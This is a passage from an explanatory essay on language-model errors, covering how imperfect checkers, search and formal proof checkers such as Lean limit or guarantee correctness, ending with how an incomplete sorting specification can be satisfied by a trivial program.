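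These figures assume that checkers never make mistakes. If they miss half of all errors, finding none in $3N$ answers shows only that the error rate is below 2 in $N$. Checkers may also reject correct answers. If they reject one correct answer in 100 and the model errs once in 10,000 answers, they would report about 100 false alarms for every real error, and someone would have to review each report.

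Rare errors are also scarce in training data. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. If only one answer in 10,000 had been wrong, the data would have contained between 13 and 30 errors, too few for a model to learn much about avoiding them. Developers can find more errors by looking where they expect them, as OpenAI does with user-flagged conversations.

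### Where a guarantee is possible

Guaranteeing that an answer is free of errors requires a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors when a model works from a supplied document, because software could compare each answer with the document and remove unsupported statements. A simple text search can reliably check exact quotations, and a library catalogue can confirm that a cited article exists. Checking a paraphrase is harder, because a person or program has to judge whether it means the same as the original and can judge wrongly.

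Search extends this approach to questions about the world, including recent events. It gives a model information beyond its training examples, so Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to a model with search. But checking an answer against a source can at best guarantee that the source supports it. The source may be wrong or out of date, and the model may search for the wrong thing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of OpenAI's paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) count search and other tools among the effective remedies, but note that errors persist even in the best models.

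Mathematics allows stronger guarantees. A calculator gives the right sum whether or not the model could have worked it out. For some branches of mathematics, a program can in principle settle every question. Imamura's example is Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. Even there, the guarantee is useless in practice, because the time needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as $2^{2^{cn}}$, where $n$ is the length of the statement and $c$ is a positive constant.

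In mathematics, no program can find every proof, but a program can check any proof written in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and it rejects a model's proof if any step does not. A system that presents only theorems with accepted proofs can therefore guarantee them, assuming that the axioms are consistent and the checker has no bugs. The system may still fail to find proofs for many true statements, which limits how many questions it can answer.

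Formal proof can also show that a program meets a formal statement of its requirements for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tried. But the statement may not match what the user meant. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list, and the statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. A person has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.
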